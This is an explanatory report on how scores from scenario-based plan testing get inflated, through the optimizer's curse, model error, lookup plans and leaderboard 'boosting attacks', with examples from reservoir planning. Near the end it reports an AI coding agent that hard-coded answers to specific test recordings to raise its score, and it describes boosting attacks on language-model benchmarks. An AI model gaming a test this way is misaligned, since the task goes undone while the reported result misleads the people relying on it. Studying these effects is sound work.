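# Chance overfitting and deliberate exploitation when plans are tested on a known set of scenarios

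## How a plan is tested on a set of scenarios, and where the score can go wrong

Scenario testing uses computer simulation to judge a plan before anyone carries it out. Analysts run the plan through many simulated futures, record how well it does in each, and combine the results into a score. A water agency may test rules for releasing water from a reservoir this way, a bank regulator may test a bank's balance sheet, and a robotics laboratory may test a program that will steer a machine. When analysts compare several plans, they usually choose the one with the best score.

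The winning score can be too high for two reasons. The plan may have been lucky with the particular scenarios in the test, or the planner (a person or a search program) may have found a plan that does well because of some quirk of the test. Several statistical corrections for luck exist, but it is not obvious which of them still work against a planner who looks for quirks.

A *plan* is a fixed course of action or a decision rule that reacts to what happens. A *scenario* is one simulated future. The *generator* is the program or procedure that draws scenarios, and the *simulator* is the model that computes how a plan fares in one of them. The *ensemble* is the finite set of scenarios used in the test, and a plan's *ensemble score* is its average result over that set.

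### Stress-testing over many futures

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, developed Robust Decision Making (RDM), a foundational method of this kind in public planning. It is for situations of "deep uncertainty", where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely each future is, or how to value the outcomes. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents RDM as an alternative to planning around a single best-estimate future. The aim is a robust plan, one that does acceptably well over a wide range of futures even if it is the best in none of them.

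Analysts first list the uncertainties, decision levers, relationships and performance metrics. As Eker and Kwakkel (2018) explain in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, the levers make up the plans, the uncertainties vary from scenario to scenario, the relationships form the simulator, and the metrics supply the score. Analysts then run every candidate plan through a large ensemble, from a few hundred scenarios to several million, and look for the conditions in which each plan fails. This search is called "scenario discovery", and analysts usually use a classification algorithm for it. They then revise the plans based on the failures and run them again.

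The Colorado River is a current example. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's large dams, needs new operating rules for Lake Powell and Lake Mead. According to its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty), analysts started each of 400 possible sequences of river flow, or "traces", from three different levels of storage. This gave 1,200 futures for each set of rules, running from January 2027 to December 2060. The score is the percentage of futures in which the rules meet a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. Scenario discovery then described the failures in terms a water manager can use. For example, one proposal, the "Supply Driven" alternative, is likely to let the lake fall below 3,500 feet if river flow averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a ten-year drought.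 Flow in the worst ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. The final version of the environmental study also uses 400 traces, according to Callihan's *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses* (2026).

In its basic form RDM starts from plans that people have already written down. In newer variants a program writes them. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, compare three such variants on a textbook problem about a town that pollutes its lake. All three use an evolutionary algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the better ones it has already tried:

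- Many-Objective RDM searches in a single reference scenario and brings in the large ensemble only afterwards.
- Multi-scenario Many-Objective RDM repeats the search in a few more scenarios, which the analysts pick because the first batch of plans did badly there.
- Many Objective Robust Optimization (MORO) makes the ensemble score itself the thing to maximize.

For MORO, Bartholomew and Kwakkel drew a fixed set of 50 scenarios and allowed the algorithm 300,000 evaluations. They then re-tested the resulting plans on 10,000 scenarios.

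That re-test is easy to leave out. Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021), in *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness*, compare designing reservoir rules to training a machine-learning model, and checking the rules' robustness to testing the model. They note that robust-optimization studies had generally not considered how well their plans perform outside the scenarios used to produce them. This is less of a concern for plans based on stakeholders' expertise and negotiations, since nobody has trained those plans on a particular set of scenarios. But the agencies now have optimizers too. Callihan (2023) describes a set-up that couples an evolutionary algorithm to the Colorado River Simulation System, the Bureau's long-term planning model, and can generate and test thousands of policies.

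### Two errors in one score

Suppose a water agency tests 1,000 plans on 400 scenarios. A plan's ensemble score is the share of scenarios in which the water supply holds rather than fails. The agency wants to use this score to forecast how the plan will do on the actual river, but two problems make that forecast unreliable.

One source of error is that the 400 scenarios are only a sample, and the same plan would have scored somewhat differently on another 400 from the same generator. A plan's *generator score* is its average result over everything the generator can draw, weighted by probability. In the example, this is the plan's true pass rate. We assume that the true pass rates of the 1,000 plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two thirds of them lie between 67% and 73%. The agency sees only the plans' ensemble scores, never their true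 pass rates.

The other is that the generator and the simulator are themselves imperfect. How well a plan would do on average in the world is its *real value*, and this can differ from the generator score however many scenarios the agency runs. So:

ensemble score − real value = (ensemble score − generator score) + (generator score − real value)

The first bracket on the right is *sampling error*, which exists because the ensemble is finite. The second is *model error*, and it splits again. The generator may draw scenarios with the wrong frequencies, say too few long droughts. The simulator may compute the wrong consequences, say by leaving out a loss of water that happens in every real drought. Write Q for the generator's distribution of scenarios and P for the real one, f for the simulator's verdict on a plan in a scenario and g for what would really happen. With "mean" for the average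 over a distribution,

model error = (mean of f under Q − mean of f under P) + (mean of f under P − mean of g under P)

where the first bracket is the generator's share and the second the simulator's.

Some made-up numbers may help. A plan holds supply in 300 of the 400 scenarios, an ensemble score of 75%. Over everything the generator can draw it would hold in 71%. With the right mix of droughts but the same simulator it would hold in 67%, and on the real river in 64%. The score is 11 points too high: 4 from sampling, 4 from the generator and 3 from the simulator. (The split between the last two is partly a convention. Correcting the simulator first and the distribution second can give different pieces, with the same total.)

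Simulation researchers make much the same distinctions. *Uncertainty Quantification using Simulation Output* (2023) separates the effect of too few simulation runs from the effect of too little real-world data behind the input distributions, and lists a model's structure and logic as further sources of error. *Sequential Bayesian Risk Set Inference for Robust Discrete Optimization via Simulation* (2021) uses "input model risk" for the risk that the best option under the estimated distributions does poorly under the real ones. These terms mainly cover error from estimating a distribution on limited data. A generator can also be wrong because the climate has shifted and the old data no longer describe the river.

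According to *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020), error in the inputs can overwhelm the error from the simulation runs, and an analyst who ignores it may have unfounded confidence in the result. Running more scenarios from the same generator reduces the sampling error but not the model error, so a score from a million scenarios can be very precise and still wrong.

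People who use RDM might object that they never meant the score as a forecast. The Bureau of Reclamation takes roughly this position. It uses its scores to rank the alternatives, not as likelihoods of success, because it holds that there is no scientific consensus on how likely the various river flows are and that risk percentages can be highly sensitive to the set of traces. Its own set of 400 traces reflects a series of choices. The agency got 200 of them by including three existing ensembles whole and used a statistical procedure to pick the other 200.

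An error that raises every plan's score by five points doesn't change the ranking, but there is little reason to expect errors to be so even. If the set of scenarios has too few long droughts, a plan that keeps little water in reserve benefits more than a cautious plan does, and may outrank it. Only the part of the error that differs between plans affects the choice, and it affects a ranking as much as it affects a forecast.

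### Luck and exploitation

An overrated plan can reach the top of the list in two ways. In *passive selection*, the agency picks the best-scoring plan from candidates that nobody shaped to fit the test's errors. In *adversarial exploitation*, a search finds plans because the test overrates them. "Adversarial" describes the effect of the search and doesn't imply intent. For example, an evolutionary algorithm keeps whatever plans score well, including overrated ones.

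One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the test had contained different errors. Passive selection would still have chosen from the same 1,000 candidates, though the winner might have differed. Adversarial exploitation would have produced different candidates, because the search would have moved toward other weak spots.

Either kind of search can run into either kind of error, which gives four cases:

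| | Passive selection | Adversarial exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | The winner had luck with the 400 scenarios. The expected disappointment after choosing the highest noisy estimate is the *optimizer's curse*. | The search fits a plan to those 400 scenarios. The extreme case is a *lookup plan*, which stores the right actions for each known scenario and is ordinary everywhere else. |
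| Model error | The winner happens to lean on something that the generator or simulator gets wrong in its favour. | The search finds a flaw, such as a loss of water that the simulator leaves out, and builds a plan around it. |

Passive selection corresponds to regressional Goodhart in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), in which selecting by an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. Adversarial exploitation is closest to the paper's adversarial Goodhart, in which an agent with its own goals breaks the link between the proxy and the true goal. Here, adversarial exploitation also includes exploitation by search programs, which have no goals.

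Real planning often falls between the two columns. In the revision step of RDM, for example, analysts see that a plan fails in a certain type of drought and add a rule for it. If the rule helps in droughts of that type generally, the plan has improved. But the score also rises if the rule helps only because of the timing of the dry years in a few traces, in which case the analysts have fitted the plan to the ensemble.

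### What the planner can see

How far a planner can exploit a test depends on what the planner can see of it. We distinguish five levels of access.

1. No feedback before the final choice. The planner hands in a plan, the agency scores it once, and no version of the plan has had the benefit of an earlier score.

2. Repeated score queries. The planner submits a plan, sees its score, changes something and submits again. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool* offers this to the public. Users build operating rules for the two lakes out of up to 48 combinations of basic concepts, run them on the Bureau's own simulator, and see how robust they are over more than 8,000 combinations of river flow, demand and starting conditions. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies of their own, and the Bureau of Reclamation credits the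 tool with a major role in shaping one of the official alternatives. The agency built it for exploration and teaching, so a user who tries one variant after another is using it as intended. An optimizer of the MORO type also works at this level, since it needs only the scores, although whoever runs it normally holds the scenarios as well.

3. A copy of the ensemble. The planner has the 400 scenarios on file and knows in which year each drought begins. For any one of them the planner can work out what to do with perfect foresight. Cohen and colleagues treat a policy's training performance on an individual scenario in just this way, as a best case that no real operator could count on.

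4. The code of the generator and the simulator. The planner can now draw as many new scenarios as the computing budget allows, and can read the simulator line by line. This is a common situation in research. The model that Cohen and colleagues use for northern California's reservoirs is open source, and anyone can see that it updates each reservoir once a day from inflow, release and evaporation, and can ask what such an update leaves out.

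5. A better model of the world than the simulator's. Someone with the code knows what the simulator computes. To know which of those computations are false takes knowledge of the river.

The last level does not require the fourth. An irrigation district may know how much its canals leak without opening the agency's code, and may notice that the scores don't account for the leakage. It can then report the fault or propose a plan that sends more water through the canals.

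## How choosing the best score inflates it by chance

Suppose the people who wrote the water agency's 1,000 plans never saw a score, so nobody fitted a plan to the 400 scenarios and each plan's ensemble score is right on average. The highest score will probably still be too high. A plan's rank depends partly on how good it is and partly on luck in which scenarios were drawn, so the top plan has usually had better luck than average.

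In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) worked out this effect for decision analysis, where analysts estimate each option's value and recommend the option with the highest estimate. The name seems to come from their paper, according to a 2026 statistics blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, though Harrison and March had described "postdecision surprises" in 1984.

### Why unbiased scores still disappoint

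Let b be the plan with the highest generator score and w the plan with the highest test score. We don't know which plan b is, but it stays the same whatever scenarios the agency draws, while w can change from draw to draw.

- In every draw, w scores at least as high as b, because w won.
- Over many draws, b's ensemble score averages out to b's generator score, because b's score is unbiased.
- The generator score of b is at least as high as that of w, because b is the best plan.

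So the winning ensemble score is, on average, at least as high as the best generator score on the list, which is at least as high as the winner's own generator score. The gap closes only if b gets the top score every time. The argument doesn't assume a bell curve or independent errors across plans. It also doesn't imply that any single score is biased on its own. If the agency had picked plan 612 before the test, its score would have been a fair estimate.

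The simplest example in Smith and Winkler has three options, all worth zero, with independent estimates whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85 purely by chance.

Expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) traced the original figures to an error in their simulation. The expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 rather than 0.05 when they are two apart, even though the analyst in the second case picks the best option 92% of the time.

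### How the gap grows with the number of plans

Take K plans that are equally good, with errors that follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The winner's inflation is then just the largest of the K errors, M. For any positive number t,

exp(t × mean of M) ≤ mean of exp(t × M) ≤ K × exp(t²s²/2)

The left-hand step holds because the exponential function curves upward. The right-hand step holds because the largest of K positive numbers can't exceed their sum, and each term in that sum averages exp(t²s²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

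mean of M ≤ (ln K)/t + ts²/2

The right side is smallest when t = √(2 ln K)/s, which leaves

mean of M ≤ s × √(2 ln K)

For independent errors the true figure approaches this limit, though slowly:

| Number of equally good plans | Expected inflation, in units of s | √(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The inflation grows fastest over the first few plans compared. An agency that compares ten plans already has nearly half the inflation of one that compares a thousand, and going from a thousand to a million raises the inflation by only 50%.

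The derivation doesn't assume independence, so the limit also holds for correlated plans, though their inflation is usually well below it. In a scenario test, all the plans run through the same 400 futures, so a draw with unusually many droughts lowers all their scores. Each plan's error has a part that all plans share and a part of its own. The shared part averages zero and doesn't affect which plan scores highest. If the correlation between any two plans' errors is r, each plan's own part has a standard deviation of s × √(1 − r). The expected inflation is therefore the figure for independent plans multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

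So K can be a poor guide to how much an agency has searched. A thousand versions of one plan, each with a slightly different trigger level, pass and fail in nearly the same scenarios. At a correlation of 0.9, they inflate the winning score by about 1.0 units of s, which is less than the inflation from ten unrelated plans.

### The agency's 1,000 plans

In the running example the true pass rates follow a bell curve with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 3 points. A plan that passes 70% of the time has a sampling noise, over 400 independent scenarios, of

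√(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) = 0.023

or about 2.3 points. (The noise is slightly smaller for better plans, which we ignore.) Treat the errors as independent between plans for now. The scores then spread more widely than the true rates do, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 2.3²), or about 3.8 points. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winning plan shows

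70 + 3.24 × 3.8 ≈ 82%

The winning plan's expected true rate is lower than the 82% the agency would announce. About 63% of the variance in the scores (9 out of 14.25) comes from real differences between plans, and the rest comes from noise. The same proportion of the winner's 12.2-point lead over the average plan is expected to be real. Adding that to the average of 70% gives an expected true rate of 70 + 0.63 × 12.2, or about 78%.

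The agency would still have made a good choice, because the curse distorts the forecast much more than the decision. The truly best of the 1,000 plans passes in about 80% of scenarios on average, so the agency loses about 2 percentage points by relying on noisy scores but gains nearly 8 over a plan picked at random.

When the plans' errors are correlated, the winner's true pass rate is higher and its score is less inflated. With a correlation of 0.5, the winner scores about 81% and has a true pass rate of about 78.6%, so the gap drops from 4.5 points to 2.5. This is a good reason to run every plan on the same scenarios, which makes their errors correlated.

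Choosing the highest score leads to worse decisions when some plans have noisier scores than others. Suppose two plans both score 82%, but the agency ran one on 400 scenarios and the other on only 100. By the same reasoning as before, the expected true rates are about 78% for the first and 74% for the second. Pulling scores toward the average in this way is called shrinkage. Noise can differ between plans even if they all face the same scenarios. If the score is in dollars, a plan that earns most of its value in a few extreme years has a much noisier average than a steady one, and noisy plans rank at the top more often than their true averages justify.

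### Optimizing over a sample

An optimizer adjusts settings, such as the storage level at which cutbacks begin, rather than choosing from a list of 1,000 plans. It looks for the settings with the best average result over the sampled scenarios, a method operations researchers call sample average approximation. The same three-step argument applies. The truly best settings are fixed before the scenarios are drawn, their sample average is unbiased, and the optimizer's sample average is at least as high. So the optimizer's result is, on average, better than any plan can really achieve.

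A small example shows the size of the effect. A dam operator must commit to a release before knowing the inflow, and pays a penalty equal to the squared difference between the two. The best fixed release is the mean inflow, which gives an expected penalty equal to the inflow's variance, v. The operator doesn't know the mean, so uses the average of N sampled inflows instead. The penalty averages v × (1 − 1/N) on those samples and v × (1 + 1/N) on new inflows.

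With ten samples, the operator's score is 0.9v on the sample and 1.1v in later use, when 1.0v was possible. Half of this gap comes from the sample score looking better than it should. The other half is a real loss, because the operator tuned the release to the sample average instead of the true one. Rules with more settings can fit the sample more closely. In ordinary least-squares fitting with d settings, the 1/N terms become roughly d/N.

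Adding scenarios never increases the expected optimism. If we leave out each of N + 1 scenarios in turn, a plan's average score over the full set equals the mean of its leave-one-out averages. Choosing the best plan separately for each leave-one-out set gives a mean score at least as high as choosing one plan for all of them. The expected best average score on N scenarios is therefore at least as high as on N + 1.

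### Evidence from reservoirs and a lake

Cohen and colleagues studied the years 2070 to 2100 in 97 climate scenarios for northern California, based on 31 global climate models. They sorted the scenarios into three groups by streamflow, snowpack and "baseline regret", which measures how much a planner with perfect foresight could improve on today's operating rules in that scenario. They then split each group at random, giving 50 training scenarios and 47 test scenarios overall. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce rules for seven different training sets and scored the rules on four test sets.

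Which scenarios were in the training set mattered more than how many there were. Rules trained on just 13 high-regret scenarios did no worse on the full test set than rules trained on all 50, and they beat rules trained on 37 low-regret ones. Adding irrelevant scenarios could even hurt. For example, adding low-regret dry scenarios to the training set made the rules worse on low-regret wet ones. The formula for sampling noise treats all scenarios as equally informative, which these were not. But the 13 scenarios were chosen for their high regret, not drawn at random from the generator, so a rule's average over them doesn't estimate its generator score.

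Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reservoir rule's performance is generally hard to maintain outside its training scenarios, which they attribute to rare extreme events. They don't report the difference between the same rules' average scores in training and testing, which would measure the curse directly. They also used the test scenarios to select rules, keeping only those that beat today's operations in every one, so the fact that all the reported rules do so is no evidence that they would in new scenarios.

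The rules have 34 settings with 60 possible values each, or about 10^60 combinations. If K is that large, √(2 ln K) is about 17, which would allow an inflation of 17 times the noise. The real figure is surely far smaller, because neighbouring rules behave almost identically and the algorithm tried only 50,000 candidates in each run.

*Bootstrap Aggregation and Cross-Validation Methods to Reduce Overfitting in Reservoir Control Policy Search* (Brodeur, Herman and Steinschneider, 2020) reports that optimized reservoir rules had overfit the historical record in recent studies, particularly its sequence of floods and droughts. A 35-year record has nearly 13,000 days but only a handful of serious droughts, and the effective sample size for a drought rule is the number of droughts.

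*Data Repository for 'Bootstrap aggregation and cross-validation methods to reduce overfitting'* (2020) describes an experiment on Folsom Reservoir in California. The experiment trained 30 rules on the actual record for 1982 to 2016 and 30 more on reshuffled versions of it, then tested the rules on reshuffled sequences from 1923 to 1981. Choosing rules by their performance on separate validation data, together with certain ways of combining several rules into one, improved both water supply and flood control on the test sequences. These methods would have had less to improve if the original rules had fitted only real features of the river.

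In the lake study, Bartholomew and Kwakkel pooled the re-tested plans from all three search methods and kept those that no other plan matched or beat on every goal. Across three versions of the problem, they kept all 35 plans from MORO, which used a fixed set of 50 scenarios. They kept only 109 of the 613 plans from the search that used five scenarios one at a time, and 9 of the 248 from the single-scenario search, because plans tuned to one scenario had usually overfitted to it.

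Fifty scenarios may still have been too few in one version, where the town can change its pollution rule only every ten years. There the five-scenario search did better than MORO at keeping the lake clean, while MORO did better on economic benefit. Bartholomew and Kwakkel think this probably happened because their particular 50 scenarios led the optimizer to exploit the lake too aggressively. This is plausible, because with 50 independent scenarios, the measured pass rate of a plan that passes 70% of the time has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Their sampling method spreads the scenarios more evenly than independent sampling, which usually reduces this noise. But they drew the 50 only once and used them for all three versions, so the explanation is untested. Repeating the search on several other sets of 50 would test it.

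Such small sets are common because searching takes a lot of computation. Testing MORO's 300,000 candidates on 50 scenarios takes 15 million model runs, and testing them on 10,000 would take 3 billion.

### Gains that don't exist

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, suggest that inflated scores are common in published research. "Winner's curse" is an older name for much the same effect. They examined 55 papers published in *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024 that estimate a model from data, use it to optimize a decision, and report the improvement. In 53 of them, the reported improvement was a model's prediction. In 35, it came from the same model used to choose the decision.

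A simulation of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work, shows how large the false gains can be. Each simulated person's chance of a job depended on the person and on the city, but not on the match between the two. Every city was filled to capacity, so no assignment could change the expected employment rate. A prediction model was trained on 33,000 simulated refugees, then used both to assign 1,000 new ones to 43 locations and to estimate how much employment would rise. With the type of model used in an influential earlier study, the estimated gain was around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee programmes range from 22% to 75%.

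An average over 1,000 people can still be far off because the optimizer chooses a city for each person, and each choice favours a city whose prediction happens to be too high. These errors point the same way, so they don't cancel in the average.

Sampling luck explains only part of the 60%. Bastani and colleagues argue that the curse can persist even if researchers train one model to choose and another, on different data, to evaluate. Using separate models corrects for pure noise, because their errors are then independent, but not for a bias that both models share, which this report calls model error. The paper constructs examples in which such a bias produces large false gains. They also caution that their simulation doesn't show that the real refugee programmes are ineffective, and note that the researchers behind one programme have since produced estimates that don't rely on a model's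 predictions.

### Why the chance version is mild

One reason the damage is small in the agency's example is that the errors are unrelated to how the plans were made. The people who made the 1,000 plans didn't know which droughts the 400 scenarios would contain, so chance affected good and bad plans alike. The agency can therefore estimate the inflation from the noise, the number of plans and their correlation.

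The other is that the errors shrink as the agency adds scenarios. For the same 1,000 plans, again with independent errors:

| Scenarios | Noise (points) | Winner's score | Winner's true rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 87.8% | 75.3% | 12.4 |
| 400 | 2.3 | 82.2% | 77.7% | 4.5 |
| 1,600 | 1.1 | 80.4% | 79.1% | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 79.8% | 79.6% | 0.2 |

Going from 400 to 1,600 scenarios halves the noise, but the gap falls by more than two thirds. If all the plans were equally good, the gap would only halve. It falls further because, with less noise, which plan scores best depends more on real differences between the plans and less on luck.

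The refugee example lacks the second feature, since more data from the same source doesn't necessarily remove a model's bias. The reservoir and lake optimizers don't fully have the first, because later candidates in an evolutionary algorithm inherit some of the earlier ones' luck on the training scenarios. The number of plans tried is then no longer the right K, so the agency can't use the formula for independent plans to work out how much to subtract from the best score.

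## What a planner can do when it knows the scenarios

Suppose the generator and the simulator are both perfect, so that only sampling error can mislead the agency. Among 1,000 plans written without seeing any scores, that error inflated the winner's result by about 4.5 points. A planner who has a copy of the 400 scenarios can inflate a result by 30 points.

### The lookup plan

The planner starts with an ordinary plan that holds supply in 70% of the generator's scenarios, and adds a table to it.

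1. For each of the 400 scenarios, the planner uses perfect foresight to work out a series of releases that holds supply to the end.
2. The planner picks something that the operator will observe early and that differs in every scenario. The first season's rainfall will do, because a simulator stores it to many decimal places and no two scenarios are likely to share a value.
3. The planner stores 400 rows, each with one rainfall value and the releases that work in that scenario.
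4. The finished plan follows the ordinary plan for the first season and then compares the season's rainfall with the table. If a row matches, it follows that row's releases. Otherwise it carries on with the ordinary plan.

In the test, every scenario matches a row, so the plan scores 100%, provided each scenario has a series of releases that works. If no releases can prevent supply from failing in 20 of them, the score is 95%. In a new draw from the same generator, the rainfall almost certainly matches no row, and the plan maintains supply 70% of the time.

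Increasing the number of scenarios to 10,000 almost eliminates the best honest plan's inflation from chance, but the lookup plan's inflation stays at 30 points because the planner can add a row to the table for each of the 9,600 new scenarios. With one release decision a year over 34 years, the table grows from 13,600 numbers to 340,000, which a computer can easily store.

The planner needs a precise key. Suppose it rounds rainfall so coarsely that a fifth of new draws match some row, and the stored releases hold supply in only half of those draws. The real pass rate then falls to 66%, which is worse than with the ordinary plan alone.

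Anyone who opens this plan will see the table. But a rule with many adjustable thresholds can have part of the same effect without a table, if an optimizer sets the thresholds so that cutbacks happen to begin just before the droughts in the 400 scenarios.

A software project produced something very like a lookup plan by accident. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two AI coding agents to write a program that uses an error-prone transcript to identify which verses of the Quran a person has recited. The agents worked unsupervised and kept any change that improved the score on 258 recordings. In all three of its runs, OpenAI's Codex stored answers to individual recordings in its program, between 19 and 41 verse numbers each time. Anthropic's Claude Code stored none, and its error score was about ten times as high as Codex's.

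In a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues added a held-out test set, told the agents about it, stopped showing them the expected answers, and isolated the runs from one another. The stored answers disappeared, but it is impossible to tell which of the four changes was responsible. Codex's programs identified and split verses better than Claude Code's on the held-out recordings, so the agent that had earlier memorized answers was also good at the real task.

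### Why plans that react have more room

A fixed plan has to use the same releases in all 400 scenarios, so a large release that helps in one may empty the reservoir in another. A plan that reacts to rainfall can use different releases in two scenarios as soon as their rainfall differs.

Suppose the operator decides each year for 34 years whether to cut deliveries. There are 2^34 fixed plans, or about 17 billion. Under a reactive plan, the first year's choice must be the same in every scenario, but the 33 later choices can differ between the 400 scenarios. That gives 2^13,201 possible combinations of choices across the ensemble.

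The earlier limit on the winner's inflation was s × √(2 ln K), where the noise s is at most 2.5 points. This gives a limit of about 17 points for the fixed plans. For the reactive plans it gives more than 300 points, which is uninformative because scores only go up to 100.

Most real operating rules are much less flexible than this. A rule that depends only on whether the reservoir is more than half full gives the same response to most droughts, so it cannot encode 400 separate answers. How much a planner can exploit the known scenarios depends on how finely the rule distinguishes between histories and how many different responses it can give.

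### An attack that needs only the scores

A planner can do much of this without ever seeing the scenarios. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how for machine-learning competitions of the kind hosted by the company Kaggle. Competitors submit answers to a test whose correct answers are hidden, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. Say the test has n yes-or-no items. The "boosting attack" has three steps:

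1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. On each item, give the answer that most of the kept lists give.

A random list gets half the items right on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The lists that land above half beat it by 0.8 standard deviations on average, so on any one item a kept list is right with probability

1/2 + 0.4/√n

This edge is tiny, but about k/2 lists have it, and their errors are independent. On a single item, the expected number of right votes exceeds half the votes by (k/2) × 0.4/√n. The standard deviation of the vote count is ½ × √(k/2). Dividing one by the other gives

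expected lead, in standard deviations = 0.56 × √(k/n)

The majority is wrong only if the vote falls short of its expected value by more than this lead. While the lead is small, each standard deviation of lead adds about 0.4 to the probability of being right (the height of the bell curve at its centre), so

gain ≈ 0.4 × 0.56 × √(k/n) ≈ 0.22 × √(k/n)

Blum and Hardt prove that the attack achieves a gain of order √(k/n) with probability 2/3 if the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n.

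If the competitor had instead fixed the k lists in advance and picked the best, the gain would be at most

1/(2√n) × √(2 ln k) = √(ln k / (2n))

Picking the best uses the luck of one list. The vote adds up the luck of hundreds. For a test with 400 items:

| Lists submitted | Score of the best list | Score of the majority vote | Either one on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 56% | 61% | 50% |
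| 1,000 | 58% | 81% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 60% | almost 100% | 50% |

With ten submissions, the attack does no better than luck. Its advantage grows rapidly once the number of submissions is comparable to the number of test items.

Simulations are consistent with this. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which only 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. The final list's leaderboard score was strongly biased, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about 50%. The attacker didn't need to know which labels counted. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), an attack on 1,000 items raised the score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. The basic version above should reach about 71%. An attacker who also reverses the lists that score below half and includes them in the vote should reach 79%.

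To use the attack on a scenario test, the water agency's planner needs two ordinary plans, A and B, that each pass 70% of the time but fail independently. Both pass in 49% of scenarios, both fail in 9%, and exactly one passes in the remaining 42%. The planner writes a rule that scrambles the digits of the first season's rainfall and uses the result as a coin toss between A and B. The planner submits 1,000 such rules, each scrambling the digits differently, keeps the ones that score above 70%, and uses their majority vote to choose between A and B.

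By the same arithmetic, the vote picks the right plan in about 92% of the scenarios where the choice matters. This gives an ensemble score of about 87%, compared with 75% for the best of the 1,000 individual rules. On new draws, every rule, including the final one, still passes 70% of the time. The planner has seen only the 1,000 scores, not the scenarios themselves. The Bureau of Reclamation's tool lets people combine only operating concepts from a fixed menu, so it offers no obvious way to enter a rule about scrambled digits.

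In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks in this way. Their random rules chose which of two existing models would answer each question. They also restricted the feedback. In one version, the attacker learned a rule's overall score only if it was the highest so far. In another, the attacker saw a rule's score on each task unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on every task and better on at least one.

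When feedback was limited to records, the final rule beat all the genuine models on the reused questions in 48.5% of trials on average, compared with 95.2% when feedback included scores by task. It never came first on the held-out questions. Planners often work with something close to the second, more vulnerable kind of feedback, because scenario tests usually score several goals at once, such as supply, flood control and cost, and the many-objective searches used in water planning keep any plan that no other plan beats on all of them.

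An agency can weaken such attacks by revealing less. One option is a "reusable holdout", which adds noise to the scores it releases. According to *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018), this method raises the number of adaptive queries that n data points can support from roughly n to roughly n².

### Natural analysts

Most people submit something they think is good, look at the score, and try to improve on it. Almost nobody submits random answers to combine them later. Blum and Hardt suggest that this behavior explains why reusing a test often does little harm. If an analyst only checks whether the latest submission is well above the previous best, most scores have no effect on their next step. Among 1,000 random lists, only seven or eight on average set a new record, whereas the voting attack uses about 500.

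Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, turned the idea into mathematics. They give the analyst a memory that changes with every answer and determines the next query. A "progressive" analyst gradually forgets: at each step, the effect of any earlier difference in memory shrinks by at least a factor λ, which is below 1. With λ = 0.9, a score from 50 queries ago has at most 0.5% of its original influence. If a suitable algorithm answers the queries, the error after k of them is, up to constants and minor factors, at most

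√(K × ln k / n), where K = ln(1/(1 − λ)) / ln(1/λ)

Here K is a rough measure of memory, not a number of plans. It is about 22 for λ = 0.9 and about 460 for λ = 0.99. For any fixed λ, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, as it does for candidates fixed in advance. This protection disappears as λ approaches 1, and at λ = 1 − 1/k the bound is again of order √(k/n).

Zrnic and Hardt also describe a "conservative" analyst, who gives each new answer less weight than the last. They show that standard optimization methods such as gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves the score, fit these definitions in various settings. This helps explain why gradient descent overfits less than one might expect of a method that reacts to every answer.

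The voting attack fits neither description, because it uses the first score as much as the last and has to store all of them until the final vote. An evolutionary algorithm is harder to classify. It discards the scores of eliminated candidates, but a lucky candidate from an early generation can have descendants in the last one.

### What happened to heavily reused tests

Two large studies in 2019 found less evidence of overfitting to reused test sets than earlier work had. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) had said that comparing scores on Kaggle's reused and single-use test sets frequently revealed significant overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarizes both 2019 studies. In one, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had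 reused for years. Accuracy dropped on the new images, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. In the other, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final results in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its authors as "deeply surprised" by these results.

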